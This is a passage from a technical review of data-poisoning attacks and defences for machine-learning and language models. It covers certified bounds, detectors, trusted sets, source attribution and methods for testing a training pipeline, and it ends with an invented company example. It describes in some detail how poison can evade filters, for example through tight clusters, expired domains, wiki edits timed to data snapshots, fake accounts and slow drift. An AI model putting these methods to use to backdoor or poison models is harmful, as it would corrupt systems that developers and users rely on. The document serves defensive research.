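A filter that misses poison still restricts what the poison can look like, and this can limit the damage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the limit for linear classifiers trained on labelled data. Their defender removes every example outside an accepted region F and trains on the rest. Let ε be the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For any model θ, the test loss after the worst possible attack is at most about

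(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point in F).

The defender trains the model to minimise total loss, so the smallest value of this sum over all θ is also an upper limit. Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter accepts. Adding 30% poison then can't raise the test loss above about 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. The second term, 0.3 × 0.2, has the same form as ε × B, the most an attacker can shift an average when a filter caps each reading.

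The calculation assumes that the training set is large enough for training loss to predict test loss, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples the model needs. It also requires a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Because it requires the clean data, it can be used to compare filters at the design stage but can't provide a guarantee for a deployed system.

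How well the filter worked depended on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true centre of each class, which no real defender would know. On photographs of dogs and fish, and on handwritten 1s and 7s, the error rate stayed at or below 4% against every attack they tried, even with 30% poison. The calculated limits were 10% for the photographs and 7% for the digits. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the defender again knew the true centres. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, so the attacker had many ways to write harmful examples that the filter would accept.

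A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that already include the poison. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could raise the error rate on the digits from 1% to 40%, though the digits were still safe with 5% or less. They put almost all the poison in one place, which moved the estimated centre and tilted the filter until it accepted points there. The moving centroid in Kloft and Laskov's network detector had the same weakness.

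### Attacks built to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past all five of their filters. Adding 3% poison raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attack places many poisoned points close together. A filter that looks for isolated examples accepts a tight cluster of six or more, because each point has five near neighbours. Filters based on averages are harder to shift with a little poison, so the attack treats their limits as constraints and searches for the most harmful points that satisfy them. To pass the loss filter, it first picks a bad model that still fits the training data well, then finds poison that leads training to that model, so the poison has a low loss when the filter checks it.

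Regularisation, a common precaution, also backfired. It penalises extreme parameter values and reduces the influence of any one example, but it can leave a model unable to fit the poisoned points, which then keep shifting its parameters.

These results are worst-case because the attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. All the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against the filters, so filters do stop attackers who haven't planned for them. Tight clusters may also be a poor choice for poisoning web data, because developers routinely remove duplicates. Koh and colleagues show that, for a two-class linear model, copies of two distinct points can do as much harm as more varied poison, but removing duplicates would eliminate nearly all of those copies. An attacker could vary the copies, but some would then look more isolated.

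### Recent detectors

A filter can now look for poison in the features that a pretrained model produces. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) presents a method meant to check pictures that software has collected from the web without human labelling. The method converts each picture into an embedding with ImageBind, an existing model with 1.2 billion parameters, and trains a simple classifier to separate normal embeddings from poisoned ones. The classifier needs examples marked as poisoned, even though the pictures need no labels for their content.

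In one test, the best classifier trained on 100 pictures and sorted the remaining 900 without error. It also did better than the alternatives on larger sets, including 140,000 pictures of faces, half of them altered. It was less reliable against the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model.

This is weaker evidence about poisoning than it looks, because the "poisoned" pictures were ordinary ones with noise designed to fool a finished classifier, and nobody trained a model on them to see whether they caused harm. The noise was also fairly strong. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each could change by about 25 steps on the usual 255-step scale, compared with 8 in the attack that ruined contrastive encoders. Gupta and Passerone don't report a test against an attacker who tries to evade the detector. This kind of detector would also miss Carlini and Terzis's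 simplest attack, because it pairs an unaltered picture with a false caption.

PatchSearch (2023), an older defence, was designed for unlabelled pictures. It trains an encoder on the suspect data, groups small patches of the pictures by their features, removes pictures whose patches look like triggers, and trains again. It needs no verified examples, but it works only against triggers that appear as visible patches.

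Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, try to make do with very few verified examples. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two known poisons. A network trained on a different dataset turns pictures into embeddings. For each unverified picture i, SAGE then computes

suspicion = Σ w_ij g_j / Σ w_ij,

where g_j is 1 if verified picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w_ij grows exponentially with the similarity between i and j. SAGE removes the picture if the result is at least 0.5. With 20 clean references and two poisoned ones, this means that an average poisoned reference must carry at least ten times the weight of an average clean one.

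The test data contained 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned. The poisoned pictures had small alterations and correct labels, and were meant to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. It removed 769 to 995 pictures in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures but still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

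Backdoors were harder to remove. The table compares their success rates on CIFAR-10 with those after Activation Clustering, the older method that removes the smaller of two groups in each class.

| Backdoor attack | No defence | Activation Clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
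| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

Activation Clustering almost eliminated the Narcissus backdoor but had practically no effect on the other three, presumably because their poison doesn't form the small, separate group that the method assumes. SAGE weakened all four backdoors, but they still worked between an eighth and nearly half of the time.

SAGE discarded about 200 clean pictures when its clean examples included equal numbers from every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random. Someone with unlabelled data can't balance the examples by class and would have to use clusters or some other substitute.

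Han and colleagues discuss attackers who adapt to SAGE, but they don't test SAGE against any. They expect the most serious threat to be poison so varied that two known examples reveal little about the rest. The poison for the agent backdoors in the 2026 pretraining study already varied widely.

Finding the two known poisons is also much harder in a large corpus. In Han and colleagues' data, 1% of pictures are poisoned, so a random sample of 200 contains two on average. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had 250 poisoned documents among the equivalent of about 155 million of the same length, so an inspector would have to read about 1.2 million to find two.

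### Poison that resembles a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data. For example, if 1% of the dog pictures in a collection have a small blue mark in the corner, an attacker may have added the mark, or a kennel club may put it on all its photographs. If the files are identical in both cases, any algorithm that sees only the files must treat them the same way, so it will either remove the kennel club's pictures or keep the attacker's.

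Detection can still be possible under this argument, but a defender has to choose an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, roughly the one that a model learns most readily from the examples that contain it. They build a detector on this assumption and prove guarantees for it. The guarantees don't apply if a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, or if the attacker accepts a weaker backdoor to avoid detection.

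Associative poisoning, an attack by Mohus and colleagues, changes how often two features occur together. It is difficult to detect for a related reason. In one example from a collection of celebrity faces, the attacker makes high cheekbones more common among men and less common among everyone else. The values after poisoning follow from the rounded shares in the clean data.

| Pictures | Clean data | After the largest possible change |
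|---|---|---|
| Neither male nor with high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |
| Male only | 29% | 0% |
| High cheekbones only | 32% | 3% |
| Both | 13% | 42% |
| **All male** | **42%** | **42%** |
| **All with high cheekbones** | **45%** | **45%** |

The attacker moves equal amounts out of the two middle groups and into the other two. The totals in the last two rows don't change, so counting men or high cheekbones doesn't reveal the attack. Outlier filters also miss it because each replacement is a typical picture.

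This version replaces 58% of the pictures, far more than someone could by adding files to a web crawl. When Mohus and colleagues varied the attacker's control in steps of five percentage points, the effect on a different pair of features grew roughly in proportion, and it was statistically significant when the attacker controlled more than 10%. The attacker must therefore control a certain proportion of the data, as in other attacks on averages.

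The poisoning is also easier to notice than Mohus and colleagues suggest. They describe the image quality of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical, but their own significance tests show worse quality scores after poisoning for one of the two generators they tested. They argue that a real victim wouldn't have a clean generator for comparison.

Checking pairs of features can reveal the attack. Mohus and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly each pair of labelled features is associated and investigating the most extreme pairs. They describe the computation needed for such checks as exponential, but for pairs it grows only with the square of the number of features. A thousand features make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can easily count, but about 166 million groups of three, which are harder.

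The bigger problem is knowing which features to count, because unlabelled data come without a list of them. Many strong associations are real, such as the one between beards and men, and may be stronger than the planted one, so removing every suspicious association would damage the data. Comparing the pool with a trusted sample helps. If an attacker replaced 10% of the pictures in the example above, the share with both features would rise from 13% to 18%. An estimate from 1,000 verified pictures has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a defender who checked this pair would probably notice the change. But across half a million pairs, chance alone would produce more than 20,000 differences of over two standard errors. A defender who didn't know which pair to check would therefore need a stricter threshold and more verified pictures.

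### What a trusted set adds

Verified examples can help even when most of the data is bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) considers a dataset in which only a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. Suppose that 10% of the readings are genuine and lie close to one value. The attacker supplies the other 90%, in nine clusters that look just like the genuine one. Any method that gives a single answer has to guess which cluster is genuine. The median also fails, because 90% poison is far above its 50% breakdown point.

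A learner can still return a short list with one answer per cluster, and one of the ten will be close to the truth. Each plausible answer needs support from about a fraction α of the data, so the list has only about 1/α separate answers. The defender then uses verified examples to choose among them, and one example is usually enough if the clusters are far apart.

Charikar and colleagues prove results of this kind for averages and for models with convex losses, provided the genuine data aren't too spread out. For a large language model, each candidate on the list might be a separately trained model, which would be very expensive. The verified examples also help only if the candidates behave differently on them. A clean model and a backdoored one behave alike on text without the trigger, so verified examples that don't contain the trigger can't be used to tell them apart.

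The trusted set must be clean. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Meta-Sift* (2023), in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisoned pictures that had altered features and correct labels. The study also tested five defences that rely on a set of clean examples. Their performance collapsed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned, and one did worse than chance with a single poisoned picture among 100. A small, carefully checked set, or data from before the attacker had access, may therefore be more useful than a large set that only looks clean.

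### What attribution adds

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, study a defender who knows which source supplied each example. A fraction ε of the sources is bad, and each source supplies b samples. Ignoring constant factors, the unavoidable error falls from ε to

ε / √b.

With 10% bad sources and 100 samples from each, this is a fall from 10% to 1%.

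A coin-toss example shows why knowing the source can help. Suppose the true rate of heads is 50% and each honest source reports 100 tosses. If the defender pools all the tosses, an attacker who controls a tenth of them can raise the overall rate to 55% by reporting only heads. But if the defender keeps the sources separate, a source with 100 heads is plainly false, because honest totals vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5.

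The attacker must now make the whole pattern of totals look like that of a coin with a different rate. If the true rate is 51%, honest totals centre on 51, and their pattern overlaps by about 92% with the pattern for 50%. An attacker who controls a tenth of the sources can fill in the missing 8%, so no method can tell the two rates apart, however many sources there are. If the true rate is 55%, the patterns differ by about 38%, which is more than the attacker can supply. More tosses per source make the patterns narrower, which further reduces the shift the attacker can hide.

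The calculation assumes that honest sources resemble one another. Qiao and Valiant also allow the honest sources' underlying rates to differ by an amount η, which makes the error of order η + ε/√b. If honest sources differ by five percentage points, collecting more data from each can't bring the guaranteed error below roughly that level. Websites differ much more than that, since a medical journal and a fan forum have few subjects or language habits in common. Knowing the source of data should help most when many sources measure the same thing, as sensors of one type do.

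Knowing the source of data can also help against an attacker who needs a fixed number of examples. A developer who accepts at most five documents from any source forces the attacker to use at least 50 sources to place 250 documents. This limit works even if honest sources differ greatly, but it also discards honest text from large websites.

### One attacker with many identities

This protection depends on ε, the fraction of bad sources, which an attacker can raise by opening more accounts (a Sybil attack). If there are 900 honest sources with 100 samples each, an attacker with one account controls 0.1% of the sources, which limits the error to around 0.01%. With 100 accounts, the attacker controls 10% of the sources, and the limit rises to about 1%. With 900 accounts, the attacker's answer has as many sources supporting it as the true one, and nothing in the data shows which sources are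 honest.

An attacker can split 10,000 samples among 100 accounts, making one unusual contributor look like 100 ordinary ones without writing any more text. To counter this, the defender has to make accounts harder to create, for instance by requiring a payment or a verified device, or recognise accounts run by the same person. Both measures burden honest contributors, especially those who want to remain anonymous.

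A domain name doesn't reliably show who is behind the data. A limit per domain would treat the Pravda network as about 150 sources. Someone who buys an expired domain takes over a source with a harmless history. A comment on another person's page appears to come from the page's owner, so an attacker who comments on 250 sites looks like 250 sources.

Identities are harder to obtain in federated learning, where phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server, which averages them. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) reassessed attacks meant to degrade such models in *Back to the Drawing Board*, and argue that earlier work often let the attacker control an unrealistically large share of the devices. In a system with 100 million phones, an attacker would need ten million phones to control 10%, and 100,000 to control even 0.1%.

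One study found that, under realistic limits, federated learning is highly robust even with simple defences that add little overhead, and this held against stronger attacks designed for the study. One such defence caps the size of each update. If no update can be longer than 1 and the attacker controls 0.1% of the devices in a round, the attacker's updates can contribute at most 0.001 to that round's average. Controlling more devices would raise this limit, but the cost of devices restricts how many the attacker has.

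These results concern attacks that degrade the model's general performance, so they don't show that backdoors would fail under the same limits. They also depend on each compromised device being real. If the server accepts updates from software that imitates phones, an attacker may be able to simulate 100,000 devices for little more than the cost of 100,000 accounts.

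## How can defenders test these assumptions in their own pipeline?

Many organisations that keep outsiders away from their training data still build it partly from public sources. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. But at least 42% of those with closed data took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from such sources. An attacker who can't get into a company's database may still be able to change content on the websites that supply it.

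Researchers often assume that attackers have much more access than this. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three even more. Few respondents had a public share in that range, because most used either a lot of public data or none. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. This criticism is fair for attacks that need a share of the data, but it has little bearing on attacks that need a fixed number of documents. If a company has ten million documents and 2% are public, outsiders may have written up to 200,000 of them, which could easily include 250 poisoned ones.

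The answers date from April to July 2023, and a third came from people at companies with fewer than 50 employees. The answers describe industrial machine learning in general, not the few laboratories that pretrain large language models. Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so they also depended on data they probably couldn't inspect. Grosse and colleagues didn't know what checks companies ran on public data.

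Official guidance leaves most of the measuring to developers. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies abroad, recommends signed records of where data came from, hash checks and filtering. The agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, but they want suppliers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

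### Who can write to each source

A developer can start by listing every source of training data and recording four things about each.

| What to record | What would raise the risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Who can add or change material | Anyone can, or nobody knows |
| How long bad edits last | Many last longer than an attacker's error in predicting the next snapshot |
| How many links lead to lapsed domains or fail a hash check | Some lapsed domains are for sale, or files have changed on domains with new owners |
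| How often training repeats the source | The model reads each poisoned document several times |

The average lifetime of a malicious edit understates the risk if an attacker can predict when the snapshot will be taken. If vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and snapshots are a month apart, an edit made at a random time has about a 0.35% chance of being in the next snapshot. For an attacker who can predict the snapshot to within an hour, the relevant figure is the share of edits that last longer than an hour, which was about a third on the English Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues identified reverted edits by searching the site's edit histories for phrases that volunteers use when they undo a change. Defenders can run the same test on other wikis with public histories.

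To find lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from two data centres, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, so that they wouldn't mistake a brief outage for a lapse. Hash failures are harder to interpret because most changed pictures are harmless. It is a much stronger warning sign if both the content and the owner have changed.

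Download software may not check the hashes published with a dataset. Two of the older face datasets came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset verified them. A developer can test for this by altering a few files in a local copy and seeing whether the download software rejects them.

Systems that retrain on live data also need a check for gradual poisoning. The agencies advise that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack and gradual ones more likely to be natural drift. An attacker can exploit this rule by changing the data slowly, as in the ANTIDOTE experiments on network monitoring. If traffic grows by 5% a week, an alarm set at a 10% weekly change will never go off, even though traffic will be up 63% after ten weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed, trusted baseline would reveal the increase,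 but the operator would still have to work out how much of it was genuine growth.

### How many marked documents survive

To estimate the inclusion probability p, a developer can run harmless marked documents through an offline copy of the pipeline and count how many reach the end. The developer doesn't need to post anything on the live web. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own local installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments in their sample.

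If none of the marked documents survives, p may still be above zero. The chance that all s of them fail is (1 − p)^s. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^s = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/s.

Suppose the developer wants to rule out an attacker who gets 250 documents into the training set from 100,000 attempts. Such an attacker needs an inclusion probability of 0.25%, so the test requires about 3/0.0025 = 1,200 marked documents with no survivors. If the attacker can make a million attempts, the test requires 12,000. These figures are based on the average number of inclusions, and an attacker could get slightly more by chance. For 100,000 attempts, keeping the chance of 250 or more inclusions below 5% takes about 1,330 marked documents instead of 1,200.

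If 4 of 1,200 documents survive, the best estimate of p is 0.33%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.76%. The attacker with 100,000 attempts could then expect up to 760 inclusions.

The choice of pages also matters. Graf and colleagues estimated a survival rate of 0.13% for random web pages. At that rate, a test with 1,200 random pages would find no survivors about a fifth of the time. If the developer marks only pages that accept comments, about 47 should survive, which gives a much more precise estimate for that stage. The developer can then measure separately how many pages accept comments.

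The bound assumes that each document passes or fails independently, but filters often accept or reject whole websites. If documents come in groups of g from the same site and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only about

s / [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

independent documents. With 100 documents from each of 12 sites and a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 documents are worth about 24, and the upper bound rises from 0.25% to about 12%. Spreading the markers over as many sites as possible avoids most of this problem.

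Dependence also makes real attacks less predictable. An average of 100 inclusions could mean about 100 every time, or a 1% chance of 10,000 and a 99% chance of none. In the second case, the attacker would usually fail but would occasionally get far more inclusions than needed.

If the pipeline rewrites text, a search for the exact marker will miss documents that were reworded but kept their meaning. The test therefore needs several kinds of marker, such as a rare string and an invented but harmless claim, and the developer should search for paraphrases of the claim.

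An offline test also leaves out moderators and crawlers. A developer can get some evidence about their effect by searching the real corpus for material that others have published to poison models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces the output of three text and code tools from public web addresses to Common Crawl and a released pretraining corpus. In the discussions the study collected, commenters in 11 threads claimed that the output gets past filters, while commenters in 16 expected filters to remove it. A match in the developer's own corpus would show that such material can reach it. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a tool may produce different text each time.

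### Does the attack need a count or a share?

A developer can test whether the count or the share of poisoned data matters by training small models with a harmless trigger, such as one that switches the output to another language. One set of runs varies the poison count k and keeps the amount of clean data N fixed, and another varies N and keeps k fixed. If only the count matters, changing N will have no effect. If the share matters, four times as much clean data will require four times as much poison for the same effect.

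Many results will fall between these extremes. If the number of poisoned examples needed grows as N^r, then

r = log(k₂/k₁) / log(N₂/N₁),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers needed with N₁ and N₂ clean examples. An r of 0 means a fixed count, and an r of 1 means a fixed share. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their German backdoor implies that r is about 0.03 for an 80% success rate.

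Small errors in r matter when a developer extrapolates to a much larger dataset. Suppose the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs rises from 250 to 300 when the clean data quadruple. Then r is 0.13, and a thousandfold increase in clean data would raise the requirement to about 620. If the rise to 300 was only noise and r is really 0, the attacker still needs only 250. Even that estimate may be too high, because the production model will usually be larger than the test models and may learn from fewer poisoned examples.

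Repeated runs are essential because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. The zero-survivor calculation applies here too. If three runs with 250 poisoned examples all fail to produce a backdoor, the chance that another run would produce one could still be as high as 63%. If 20 runs all fail, the upper bound drops to 14%. Using small models makes 20 runs practical.

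Each poisoned run also needs a clean one for comparison. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which studies the related problem of test questions leaking into training data, uses a suitable design. Its experiment continues training a 160-million-parameter model for 400 steps, using five random seeds. Every run with leaked questions has a matching clean run with the same background text, order and number of steps. Subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation unrelated to the leak.

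The paper also distinguishes the amount of leaked material in training from the amount in the audit, and the same distinction applies to poisoning tests. Testing one model on more prompts measures its behaviour more precisely, but finding out what more poison would do requires training more models.

To test for a backdoor, the developer should measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, without it, and with similar phrases. Testing for a belief shift requires a large test set. If a preference starts near 50%, it takes about 5,000 independent comparisons per model for a two-point change to equal two standard errors.

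Developers need to repeat all these measurements after each stage of post-training, with the settings they intend to use in production. A backdoor can be nearly invisible until fine-tuning, as in the experiments on agents.

The runs with a known trigger let the developer estimate how easily its models learn backdoors. They can't show that the production model has no backdoor, because an attacker may have chosen a trigger that nobody tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years.

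### Subjects with few clean documents

How far a model's beliefs shift depends on the amount of competing clean data, m, so a developer should count the clean documents on subjects where false answers would do the most harm. Random sampling doesn't work well for rare subjects. If 100 documents in a corpus of a billion concern a particular medicine, a random sample of a million will most likely contain none of them.

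*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a system that indexes complete training datasets for this kind of search. The system was built around FineWeb, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

Counting the documents that mention a medicine gives only a rough estimate of how much clean data competes with a false claim about it. Suppose 5,000 documents mention the medicine, but the developer reads 100 of them and finds that only 3 discuss the correct dose. Then only about 150 clean documents compete with a false claim about the dose. Copies of the same press release may add little, and outsiders may be able to change some of the rest, but documents about closely related medicines may offer some protection.

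A low count would raise the risk estimate for that subject even if the corpus is enormous. The developer can respond by adding verified documents on it. If there aren't many poisoned samples, the agencies also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" them until the model forgets them. But a small number can be enough for a backdoor, and the developer can't add text that competes with a secret trigger without knowing it.

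The agencies also recommend trusting web data only when many sites agree, for example by keeping a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Carlini and colleagues suggested the same approach for general web crawls. This rule forces an attacker to write to more sites, but it may also remove correct information about obscure subjects, which few sites cover. A developer should therefore count the documents on these subjects before and after applying the rule. The rule also needs to count sites with the same owner as one site.

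### How much must a filter catch?

A filter can remove most of the poison and still leave enough for an attack to work. If K poisoned documents reach the filter and k₀ are enough to plant the behaviour, the filter's recall (the fraction of poisoned documents it removes) must exceed

1 − k₀/K.

With 5,000 documents arriving and 250 sufficient, this is 95%. If 50,000 arrive, it is 99.5%.

To measure recall, a developer can seed the data with harmless examples that resemble poison and count how many the filter removes. If it removes all 59 of 59, its true recall is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Showing a recall of at least 99.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 examples without a miss. The developer also has to measure how much clean data the filter removes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of a billion clean documents, it discards ten million of them to remove a few thousand poisoned ones.

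One recall figure can't show how well a filter catches every kind of poison. At the recall rates in the SAGE tests, filtering would leave about 200 of 5,000 pictures with targeted poison in CIFAR-10, but about 2,500 of 5,000 in Tiny ImageNet. A text filter likewise needs separate tests for gibberish, invented conversations and fluent false claims.

The seeded examples should differ from those the developer used to build the filter. Gupta and Passerone did something similar when they tested their detector on picture collections unlike the ones it had trained on. In a harder test, a second team gets a copy of the filter and can revise the examples that the filter catches. If recall falls from 98% to 70%, then 70% is the better estimate of recall against an attacker who knows the filter, though it covers only the methods the second team tried. Some open-model developers publish their filtering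 tools, so an outsider could run the same test.

### An invented pipeline from start to finish

Defenders have to combine the separate measurements, because a filter may catch enough poison from one source but not from three together. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on hidden backdoors, similarly calls for examining the whole supply chain, from raw data to the working model.

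The following company and all its figures are invented. It plans to train a language model on 200 million documents, and outsiders can write to three of its sources:

- **Web comments.** The company assumes an attacker can post 100,000 comments and that moderators remove 90% of them. In an offline test, 180 of 2,000 marked comments survived the basic filters, or 9%. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.9%.
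- **A community wiki.** The attacker makes 2,500 edits. Edit histories suggest that 5% would be live when the company takes its snapshot, and 80% of marked wiki pages survive the basic filters, so p is 4%.
- **Lapsed domains.** The attacker buys domains that host 300 pages on the company's list of links. Half of the marked pages survive.

The model trains on the wiki three times and on everything else once. The company counts each pass as a separate document, which may overstate the effect of repeats.

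| Source | Attempts | Inclusion probability | Documents included | Times read | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web comments | 100,000 | 0.9% | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Community wiki | 2,500 | 4% | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Lapsed domains | 300 | 50% | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **1,150** | | **1,350** |

The company also has a poison filter, which caught 60% of seeded examples. It would leave 1,350 × 0.4 = 540 readings.

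None of the 20 small models tested with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor, while all 20 tested with 500 did. Doubling the clean data made no difference. The expected 540 readings are therefore enough to worry about. The company next calculates what each possible change would achieve on its own.

| Single change | Poisoned readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 540 |
| Double the clean data | 540 |
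| Reject pages from lapsed domains | 480 |
| Read the wiki once instead of three times | 460 |
| Raise the poison filter's recall from 60% to 80% | 270 |
| Remove web comments before training | 180 |

Removing comments lowers the backdoor risk most and is the only change that brings the number below 250. Graf and colleagues suggest this defence, as well as the less drastic step of filtering comments separately. Better recall comes close, but it would have to exceed 81.5% to bring the number below 250. Some risk remains even then, because 20 failures at that count still allow up to a 14% chance of success.

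The ranking depends on how much effort the attacker puts into each route, which no test of the pipeline can measure. Once comments are gone, an attacker could concentrate on the wiki. About 4,000 edits instead of 2,500 would bring the total back to 250 readings, and about 9,200 to 500. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with larger budgets for each source and look next at how long wiki edits last.

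The best change is different if the attacker wants to spread a false claim about one of the company's products. Suppose only 60 clean documents discuss the product, all the poison concerns it, and the filter catches the same 60%, leaving 540 poisoned documents. The counting model, k/(k + m), then gives the false claim a probability of 540/600 = 90%. Removing comments lowers this only to 75%. Keeping comments and adding 1,000 verified documents about the product lowers it to 34%, but does nothing to stop a backdoor with a secret trigger.
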